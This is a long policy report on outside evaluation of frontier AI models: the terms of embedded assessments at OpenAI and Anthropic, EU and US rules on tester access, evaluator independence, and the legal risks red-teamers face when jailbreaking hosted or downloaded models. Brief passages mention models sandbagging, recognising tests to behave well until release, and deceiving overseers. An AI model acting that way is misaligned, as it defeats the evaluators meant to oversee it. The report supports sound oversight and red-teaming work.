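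METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess whether OpenAI's alignment tests measure what they are meant to measure. Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models' internal mechanisms, will monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) thinks it resembles ordinary contract work. It could make models safer, but it is weaker evidence of public accountability than the other three assessments.

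The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of METR's agreement with Anthropic. "Usual practice" means OpenAI's general policy, not a known term of that particular agreement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams see them | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code, training data and results | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A few models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Model internals, for monitoring training runs |
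| Staff interviews | METR had asked for private interviews; final terms unclear | Approved staff; Apollo can suggest others | Extent unclear | Approved researchers | Works with OpenAI researchers; extent unclear |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October; end date unclear | Four months | Length unclear; second assessment provisional | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Redactions by the company | Narrowly defined; METR can question them publicly | Confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Usual practice: confidential material | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Usual practice: confidential material |
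| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Usual practice: no approval of the full text | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models | Findings published as work proceeds |
| Payment | METR accepts no payment | Usual practice: payment offered | METR accepts no payment | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Usual practice: payment offered |

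An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations but receives model access and tokens from companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could make METR's other work harder by withdrawing them.

### What redactions leave for the reader

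The publication terms changed while the companies were negotiating. Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on from that demand. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information redacted, not approval over the full text of reports.

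Even an evaluator who controls her conclusions may be unable to show readers the evidence for them. This happened to METR in a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

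Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

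This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but a weaker one for withholding evidence that a safeguard failed, unless the details would help someone get around the safeguard. Outsiders can't tell which kind of information is missing unless the evaluator can describe it. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust its judgement.

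In the earlier exercise with four companies, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. How much a company redacts therefore probably depends heavily on the subject. Evidence about research speed is unusually valuable to competitors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a different restriction. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. If the internal model deceived its overseers and the released ones didn't, the public report would have to omit that finding. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, so it could still act on the finding.

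Transluce can report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the same committee. These rights give OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests arbitrarily, but Transluce can't overrule a refusal.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Critics soon pointed out that the November agreements provide less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

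Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had said that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Judging by the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised.

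OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The lack of standards explains why the first agreements are experimental, but not why they fall short of OpenAI's own promise. The claim that access will deepen has some support, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details.

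Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and calls the assessors credible, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. A narrow assessment can still find serious problems. If Apollo can see a training run's data and rewards, it can discover that the run rewarded deception without reading every employee's messages.

Access to employees matters most when assessors don't know what to look for. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

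Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If it had no access to those logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken rumours and also gives it considerable control over information that exists only in employees' memories.

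Employees may also fear the consequences of talking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, though their account does not establish that this was the reason. Fear of dismissal could still discourage others from approaching an assessor, especially if OpenAI would know. Private interviews, which METR proposed to developers in October, would reduce that risk.

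### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already worked inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach in July. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit initially spent two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

If all three worked eight hours on each of those days, they had 144 person-hours. At five minutes per transcript, they could have read about 1,700 if they had done nothing else. With 50,000 transcripts, they would have had about ten seconds for each. Apollo's team of six, working full time for four months, would have roughly 28 times as many person-hours as the METR inquiry.

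The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. In their report, they acknowledge that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out important details.

People can check the agents' work, but that takes time too. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 transcripts and marks nearly all of them as harmless. If the researchers read a random 300 of those marked harmless and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that the agent was wrong about fewer than about 1 per cent of them. The agent could still have missed almost 500 transcripts, one of which might explain the whole incident.

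A longer visit would allow more checking, but Greenblatt also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together. An investigator can have every message the agents exchanged and still misread why they acted.

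## What laws and standards say about tester access

Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR and Apollo access on terms the companies had agreed to, and either company could have refused. Few laws limit that freedom. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published around the start of October 2026, no law required third-party evaluations or said how extensive they should be. The European Union comes closest to having such a law. Its voluntary code commits companies that sign it to outside testing, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a model and test it.

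The table compares these two with AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, and the White House Accord, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026.

| | EU code of practice | European Commission's powers | AEF-1 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives access | Companies that signed the code and have a model with "systemic risk" | Any provider of a general-purpose model, on request | No developer is bound | The six signatories, by promise |
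| To whom | Qualified outside evaluators the company appoints | Commission staff or experts the Commission appoints | Evaluators that adopt the standard | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| How deep | "Adequate", including internals where appropriate | Up to weights, source code and employee-level access | Enough for the property under test | Open |
| How long | At least 20 business days for most tests | Set case by case | At least 20 business days often needed | Open |
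| After a refusal | The company loses a recognised way to show that it obeys the AI Act | Fines | The evaluator reports what was missing | No legal penalty |

### The EU code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way for companies to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part on testing and a statement by the experts who led the drafting. These experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

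A company that signs has to assess each such model before release for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control. It must run its own tests and appoint qualified outside evaluators, who need expertise in the danger concerned, sound information security and, if they will see trade secrets, an agreement to protect them. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission.

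Under the code, evaluators should get "adequate" access. This includes activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and a helpful-only model, but only "as appropriate". The code does not state which tests call for which kind of access, and Charnock and colleagues designed AL1 to AL3 to fill that gap. A company could argue that prompts and a helpful-only model are enough. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they soon won't be, because a deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until it is released. Apollo wants white-box access so that evaluators can look for this recognition even when the model doesn't mention it in its reasoning. The results on sandbagging support Apollo's concern more strongly than its proposed remedy, since Taylor's blue team could study activations and still cleared a model that was hiding its abilities.

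The code also covers testing after release. Signatories must publish criteria for choosing evaluators and give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

One of the two exceptions to outside testing before release applies when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This means roughly that it scores no higher on quick benchmarks and creates no new route to harm. The reference can be a model that was on sale before the code appeared, even if no outsider ever evaluated it. This exception suits minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself.

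The second exception applies if the company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The company may then release the model without an outside evaluation, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

In either case the company must explain its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If outsiders took part, it must explain why it chose them and describe the access and resources they received. The Office can therefore compare what different companies provide, although the public may see only a summary. The code gives evaluators who are turned away no right to demand access.

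### When the Commission does the testing

A company that declines to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta declined in July 2025, so it has to show its compliance by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the AI Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission's request must give the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Under the Act, those fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

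Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but gives little other detail on access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lets the European Commission ask for the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can reach. That is more access than METR has at Anthropic, where the model's architecture is off limits.

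The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed so that rate limits don't hold up the tests. It can order the company to switch off logging, which would help keep the test questions secret.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the law. This is the strongest sanction in any of the four instruments. It would have much less effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

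These powers are a poor substitute for routine testing before release. The Commission has to choose a model, consult the member states' representatives, and give reasons. It also needs people who can use the access. In 2025, the experts who drafted the code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there had the job of following the newest developments.

### Twenty days on paper

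The code requires that evaluators get enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that the code requires at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is slightly stronger than its wording.

Evaluators have often had far less than the 20 working days in the code's example. Anthropic gave outside testers about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, and Apollo and AISI had less than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio had also narrowed the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a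 public release.

The four days did not necessarily breach the code, because a company may have several evaluators and a narrow test may need less time than a broad one. But biological risk is one of the dangers the code names, and a shorter test is hard to justify for a new flagship model.

Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't build new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, or repeat a run that failed. Giving them more time takes up the developer's staff hours and may delay the launch. Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before release, so evaluators who start 20 business days early may test a version that differs from the one customers get. A developer could deal with this by giving them an early version for most of the work and the final one for a few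 days of repeat tests.

A company that follows the code's examples in full has to start much earlier than most companies seem to. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate contracts or fix faults.

AEF-1 is a standard written by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess whatever property is under test. It also includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest that evaluators answer in public, which is how SecureBio's four days became known.

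SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published how it applies it. It asks developers for a model version close to the one customers will get and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received, how long it had them and who paid. It keeps control of its methods and conclusions, and never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers can have confidential information removed from its reports, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. If anything is removed, SecureBio states whether that affects its conclusions.

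None of this obliges a developer to agree. If the developer refuses, an evaluator can only publish the shortcomings or withdraw, and withdrawing may leave the model with no outside test. A short test with a frank account of its limits is probably better than none, provided that the developer doesn't present it as a full evaluation.

Governments have also begun to write guidance for evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States. The document excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, so it offers little help with much of the testing in this report.

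### Open-weight developers

The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a signatory has to complete the full assessment, including the outside evaluation, before it puts such a model on the market in any form.

The test should also be harder for open weights. Evaluators have to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and the safeguards have to be robust enough for the planned release, with fine-tuning attacks given in the code as an example of what they should withstand. Since anyone can retrain a downloaded model, a company that tested only the version with its refusals intact would not meet this standard. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is close to what the code seems to require, except that outsiders only reviewed the experiments.

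Publishing a model's weights lightens some of a company's duties. It is one accepted way to give evaluators access after release. It may not be enough, because the company must also give them the version with the fewest safeguards, and the published version has usually been trained to refuse some requests. A company does not have to protect weights from theft once they are public, or if the model is weaker than one that people can already download.

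The code makes an exception for companies that can show their model is no more dangerous than a reference model, but this is harder for open-weight developers to use than it looks. To use a rival's open model as the reference, a company needs all the information a full risk assessment would require, and the weights alone don't provide that. This makes the code stricter than the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

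### Promises and bills in the United States

The White House Accord commits OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. That wording would cover both METR's staff at Anthropic and a consultant who only read policy documents. NPR describes the Accord as a sign that there would be no government regulation for now.

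CAISI's testing of American models also depends on voluntary agreements, which it extended in May to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The administration was then considering an order to give government reviewers early access to new models. Hatheway objected that a review with no power to block a release would not be meaningful oversight, particularly if the companies helped to design it.

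State laws have so far concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals mainly with developers' own safety plans and with reports of serious incidents. Two California bills from 2025 concern the evaluators. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers who obtained a certificate get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

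### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

Under the EU code and the Accord, the company picks its own evaluator. This is practical because the company knows which dangers are most relevant to a new model, has to trust the people who will see its secrets, and can move quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims and add expertise it lacks, "where appropriate". If that is their purpose, the company is well placed to know what help it needs.

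A company is less well placed to choose its own evaluator. Suppose each of five qualified evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of missing a given danger, independently of the others. An evaluator picked at random will miss it 20 per cent of the time. But there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the five will miss it, and a company that could tell which one could hire that evaluator. No company can predict this perfectly, but it can learn from past reports which evaluators are lenient.

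Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". METR acknowledges that relying on developers for models and computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of the people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, whereas the press releases about Anthropic's partnership with Accenture did not address Accenture's conflict of interest.

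Accreditation would still let companies choose their evaluators, but only from those an outside body had approved. It would exclude incompetent evaluators and could impose common rules on conflicts of interest. But an approved evaluator would still depend on the company for its next contract, so the approving body would have to check finished work and be willing to withdraw approval.

The accreditor would also need to decide what counts as a proper evaluation. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, backs a scale of four assurance levels. The lowest, as described in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), resembles the limited outside testing companies already allow. If a certificate named the level, customers would at least know how much the evaluator had been able to examine. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the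 Evaluators?* adds that evaluation has to keep pace with updates, because a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Fathom has lobbied for laws that would create independent verification bodies, so it has a stake in this approach.

Strict independence rules could leave very few people to accredit. NPR's sources put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, says that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. AVERI itself has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

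When a government assigns testers, the company no longer chooses them. Under the European Commission's new regulation, for example, the Commission appoints experts from an open call or its scientific panel. It considers any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because a ban would exclude many of the evaluators with the most experience of unreleased models.

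Some organisations already work for both public bodies and developers. SecureBio, for example, assesses models for OpenAI and Anthropic and belongs to a group led by FAR.AI that won a three-year Commission contract to develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Public contracts make evaluators less dependent on developers but more dependent on governments, which have their own interests, as the announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek results showed. Hatheway also points out that CAISI concentrates on national security, and would prefer a network of university and non-profit institutes that could study privacy and false information as well.

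AI companies can pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, because donations are too small and unpredictable. An evaluator who gave one company a bad report would then not lose that company's fee. If a public body also chose the evaluators from an accredited list, the fund would remove most of the financial pressure on them, though they would still need the companies to grant access. The proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. AI companies founded the Forum, so it should not also decide which evaluators receive the money.

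## Legal risks for outside testers and how safe harbours work

Many outside testers have no agreement with the developer. Suppose a university researcher buys an ordinary account with an AI company and runs a scanner that sends its chatbot 20,000 prompts asking for things the company forbids. She finds a jailbreak that works about 40 per cent of the time. On the second day the company closes her account. She opens another, finishes the scan and wants to publish.

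The tester has almost certainly broken her contract. She probably hasn't broken American copyright law, but her position under computer-crime law is less clear. If any of her prompts asked for sexual images of children, she may have committed a serious crime.

### Losing the account

A company's terms of service are the contract a user accepts when opening an account. They include a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model and usually bans more than the law does. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others banned much of what red-teamers do, including jailbreaking. The terms also let the companies sue users, or close their accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

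Account suspension is the more likely penalty. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what the testers had done.

In one public case, an artist found that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted material, and reported his first results. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney banned him twice and added a warning about legal action to its terms. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. In its terms at the time, Midjourney told users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Repeated suspensions without refunds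 can cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the tester's credit card and email address.

A lawsuit over the scan alone seems unlikely, since the researcher paid for her prompts and the company would have to show what it had lost. But losing her account could stop any other work she does with the same model. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that the implied threat of a ban discourages safety research even when the company never carries it out.

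The evidence for this effect is mostly informal. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder attacks, tested text rather than images, or waited to see what happened to others. These accounts come from conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with safety research. The effect may be greatest on people who never started such research, but nobody has counted them.

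### When a test becomes unauthorised access

The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who access a computer without authorisation or who exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue, though they usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Those losses can include the cost of investigating what happened.

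In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. Although his purpose was forbidden, the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, the researcher probably didn't violate the CFAA by sending forbidden prompts from her first account.

A tester who opens a second account after a ban takes a greater legal risk than she did with her first. In 2016, a federal appeals court found that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it continued after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The tester's position is similar, especially if the company that banned her has written to her, though a judge might treat a brief automated suspension notice differently from a lawyer's letter.

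A company may also accuse a tester of hacking in a dispute about something else. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's own research into the model amounted to hacking.

In 2022, the US Justice Department reduced testers' risk of criminal charges by adopting a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To qualify, testers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harming people, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety.

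The policy helps AI testers who look for security flaws much more than those who look for other problems. The researcher has found a security flaw if she shows that an attacker can make the chatbot reveal customers' passwords, but evidence that it gives worse financial advice to women, though important, isn't obviously evidence of a security flaw. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors. The company can still sue, a state can apply its own computer-crime law, and a later administration can change the policy.

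The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for public-interest research. The British government said in December 2025 that it was considering such a defence for security researchers, but a Home Office consultation was still pending in April 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about laws on security research. The United Nations convention against cybercrime, which countries can sign until the end of 2026, leaves protection for researchers to each country's own law (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). Testers may therefore break the law in the country where a company's servers are by running a scan that is legal where they live.

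### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to bypass technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by breaking the encryption on a film. Every three years, the Library of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers already have one, but it may not cover someone looking for bias or hate speech.

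In the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters wanted to extend it to all "trustworthiness" research, which would include tests for discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. These supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, a group of academics, and HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of such research.

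Several industry groups objected that the wording could cover every DVD player with an AI feature, that supporters had not identified any access controls they needed to get round, and that new rules for AI should come from legislators.

The Register accepted that the research was valuable and would probably count as fair use if it involved any copying that mattered. She still recommended refusing the exemption because she found that section 1201 wasn't what prevented the research. The companies controlled the systems and could close a tester's account even if the tester had an exemption. The Librarian of Congress followed her advice in October 2024.

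Her reasoning applies to most of what the researcher in the example did. Password systems control access to a work, so breaking into one could violate section 1201. But someone who opens a second account enters a valid password, and most federal trial courts have held that using a valid password is not circumvention, even without permission.

Rate limits only require a user to slow down, so a program that waits and tries again is complying with them. Supporters also mentioned testers who spread their requests over several internet addresses. The Register thought this probably wasn't circumvention either, although she had little evidence on the practice.

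In her view, filters, system prompts and refusal training do not control access in the sense the law requires, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets past them. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals, which makes it hard to describe refusal training as a lock.

The supporters' evidence did not help them much. The researchers in one study had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. The Register agreed that suspensions and rate limits had hampered the study, but nothing suggested that fear of section 1201 had done so. The supporters' proposed wording was also flawed. Part of it covered tests done with the permission of the system's owner or operator, which uninvited testers don't have, and testers with permission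 don't need the exemption.

People who work with researchers disagree about how much the decision protects them. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that good-faith testers could now use the techniques the Register had discussed "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* is more cautious, noting that the decision is not an exemption and that breaking encryption for AI research with no security purpose probably remains illegal.

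Researchers are safer reading the ruling cautiously, because the Register was interpreting the law on what she called a thin record, and a court could disagree with her. She also said she wasn't approving the opening of new accounts, only finding that section 1201 didn't cover it. Opening the second account could therefore be lawful under section 1201 and still expose the researcher to a CFAA claim. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* accepts that the ruling reduced the legal risk but gave less protection than its supporters had asked for.

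The Register invited them to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their work. The deadline for petitions in the next round was 24 August 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists some for the existing security-research exemption. *Policy Pulse* counts four, including one from the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin. According to the Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The security exemption should therefore continue until October 2030.

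AI research has no existing exemption from section 1201 to renew, so any protection would have to come from a new or expanded one. The Copyright Office has sorted requests for new and expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must send their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and final replies are due a month later. Supporters of AI research would need an example of a test that someone abandoned because of section 1201 to succeed where the 2024 petition failed. A researcher who had to decrypt part of a model on a phone to test it for bias would be a better example than one who lost an account.

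### What she may publish

The researcher never signed a confidentiality agreement, so she is freer to publish than most evaluators whom developers invite. She only has to check whether the ordinary terms of service restrict publication.

A tester who reports a jailbreak through a bug bounty could lose some of her freedom to publish it. Some bounty programmes require testers to keep quiet until the company has fixed the problem or given permission. If she wants both the payment and the right to publish, she should read the programme's rules before she submits the report.

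Even without such an agreement, a tester has to decide how much to disclose. If she publishes the full jailbreak, other people can use it before the company responds, but if she publishes only a success rate, nobody can check it. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers differed on whether to warn the company first and whether to release their prompts, and that some showed their results only to close contacts.

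Researchers have compromised on how much to publish. Some of the studies that supporters gave the Copyright Office printed a few shortened examples, and others left out the model's answers. A researcher could publish her scoring method, the number of attempts and the success rate for each type of request, and give the prompts only to the company and to people who want to repeat the test.

### Material that is illegal to create

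Some content is illegal to make, whatever the tester's purpose. Longpre and colleagues note that asking a model for such content can itself be a crime in some countries, especially if the model produces images or video. A company's promise not to sue can't give testers permission to break criminal law.

The legal risk is clearest with sexual images of children. A tester can't safely check whether an image generator will produce them by asking it to, because if it does, she may have created an illegal image and now possess it. A scanner increases the risk, since it may send such a request hundreds of times with different wording and save every result.

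In November 2025, the UK government proposed a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can make these images. Because the protection depends on who the tester is, the researcher in the example would be covered only if she worked with an authorised organisation.

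This is more restrictive than the Justice Department's approach to security research, which depends on how the researcher behaves. The restriction is reasonable because a successful test produces the material the law is meant to prevent, and someone then has to store it securely or destroy it. It also means that very few people can check a developer's claim that its model won't produce such images. Others have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether an authorised body has checked the training data against its lists of known illegal images.

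Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments publish clear rules on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, protect responsible testers from prosecution. They think legislators may have to write this protection into statute, because a policy on prosecution is easier to withdraw.

### The same test on a downloaded model

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model and tests it on her own computer has no account to lose. She also needs nobody else's permission to use the machine, so the CFAA is of little concern. The Register of Copyrights found no example of section 1201 obstructing research on downloaded models, and cited Longpre and colleagues' observation that red-teamers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because nobody could close their accounts.

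The researcher still has to follow the licence that comes with the weights. Some licences allow almost any use, such as Apache 2.0, a standard open-software licence that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Others include a usage policy much like the one for a hosted chatbot. Longpre and colleagues point out that Meta could withdraw the right to use Llama 2, and that its licence ended if someone used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property. An artist who tested Llama 2 for copied text could therefore lose the right to use the model by taking the results to court.

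A company that withdraws a licence can't retrieve weights that have already been downloaded, but it can claim that further use is unlawful. The strength of that claim is uncertain because, as The Register noted, nobody has settled whether copyright protects generative models. If it doesn't, the company would have to rely mainly on the licence as a contract, which is harder to enforce against someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

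Laws on illegal content apply in full to research on open-weight models, and the risk may be greater than with a hosted model. No company filter will stop an illegal image before it appears, and the image will be on the researcher's own disk. Publishing a version of the model with its refusals removed may also raise new legal questions, since the researcher would be distributing a product as well as reporting a finding.

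| Source of risk | Hosted model | Downloaded model | Can the developer remove the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Loss of the account; possible claim for breach | Loss of the licence; possible claim for breach | Yes |
| CFAA | Low while the account is valid, higher after a ban | Low on the tester's own computer | It can give up its own claims and call the access authorised |
| Section 1201 | Low for prompts, higher for breaking passwords or encryption | Low unless she has to break encryption | It can give up its own claims |
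| Confidentiality | Only if she accepted such terms | Only if she accepted such terms | Yes |
| Illegal content | High for sexual images of children | High for sexual images of children | No |

### Two promises to testers

Developers could remove much of this risk by promising not to act against responsible testers. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises: a legal safe harbour, in which the company agrees not to sue testers, and a technical safe harbour, in which it agrees not to suspend or restrict their accounts. They argue that testers need both, since a researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose the access she needs for her work.

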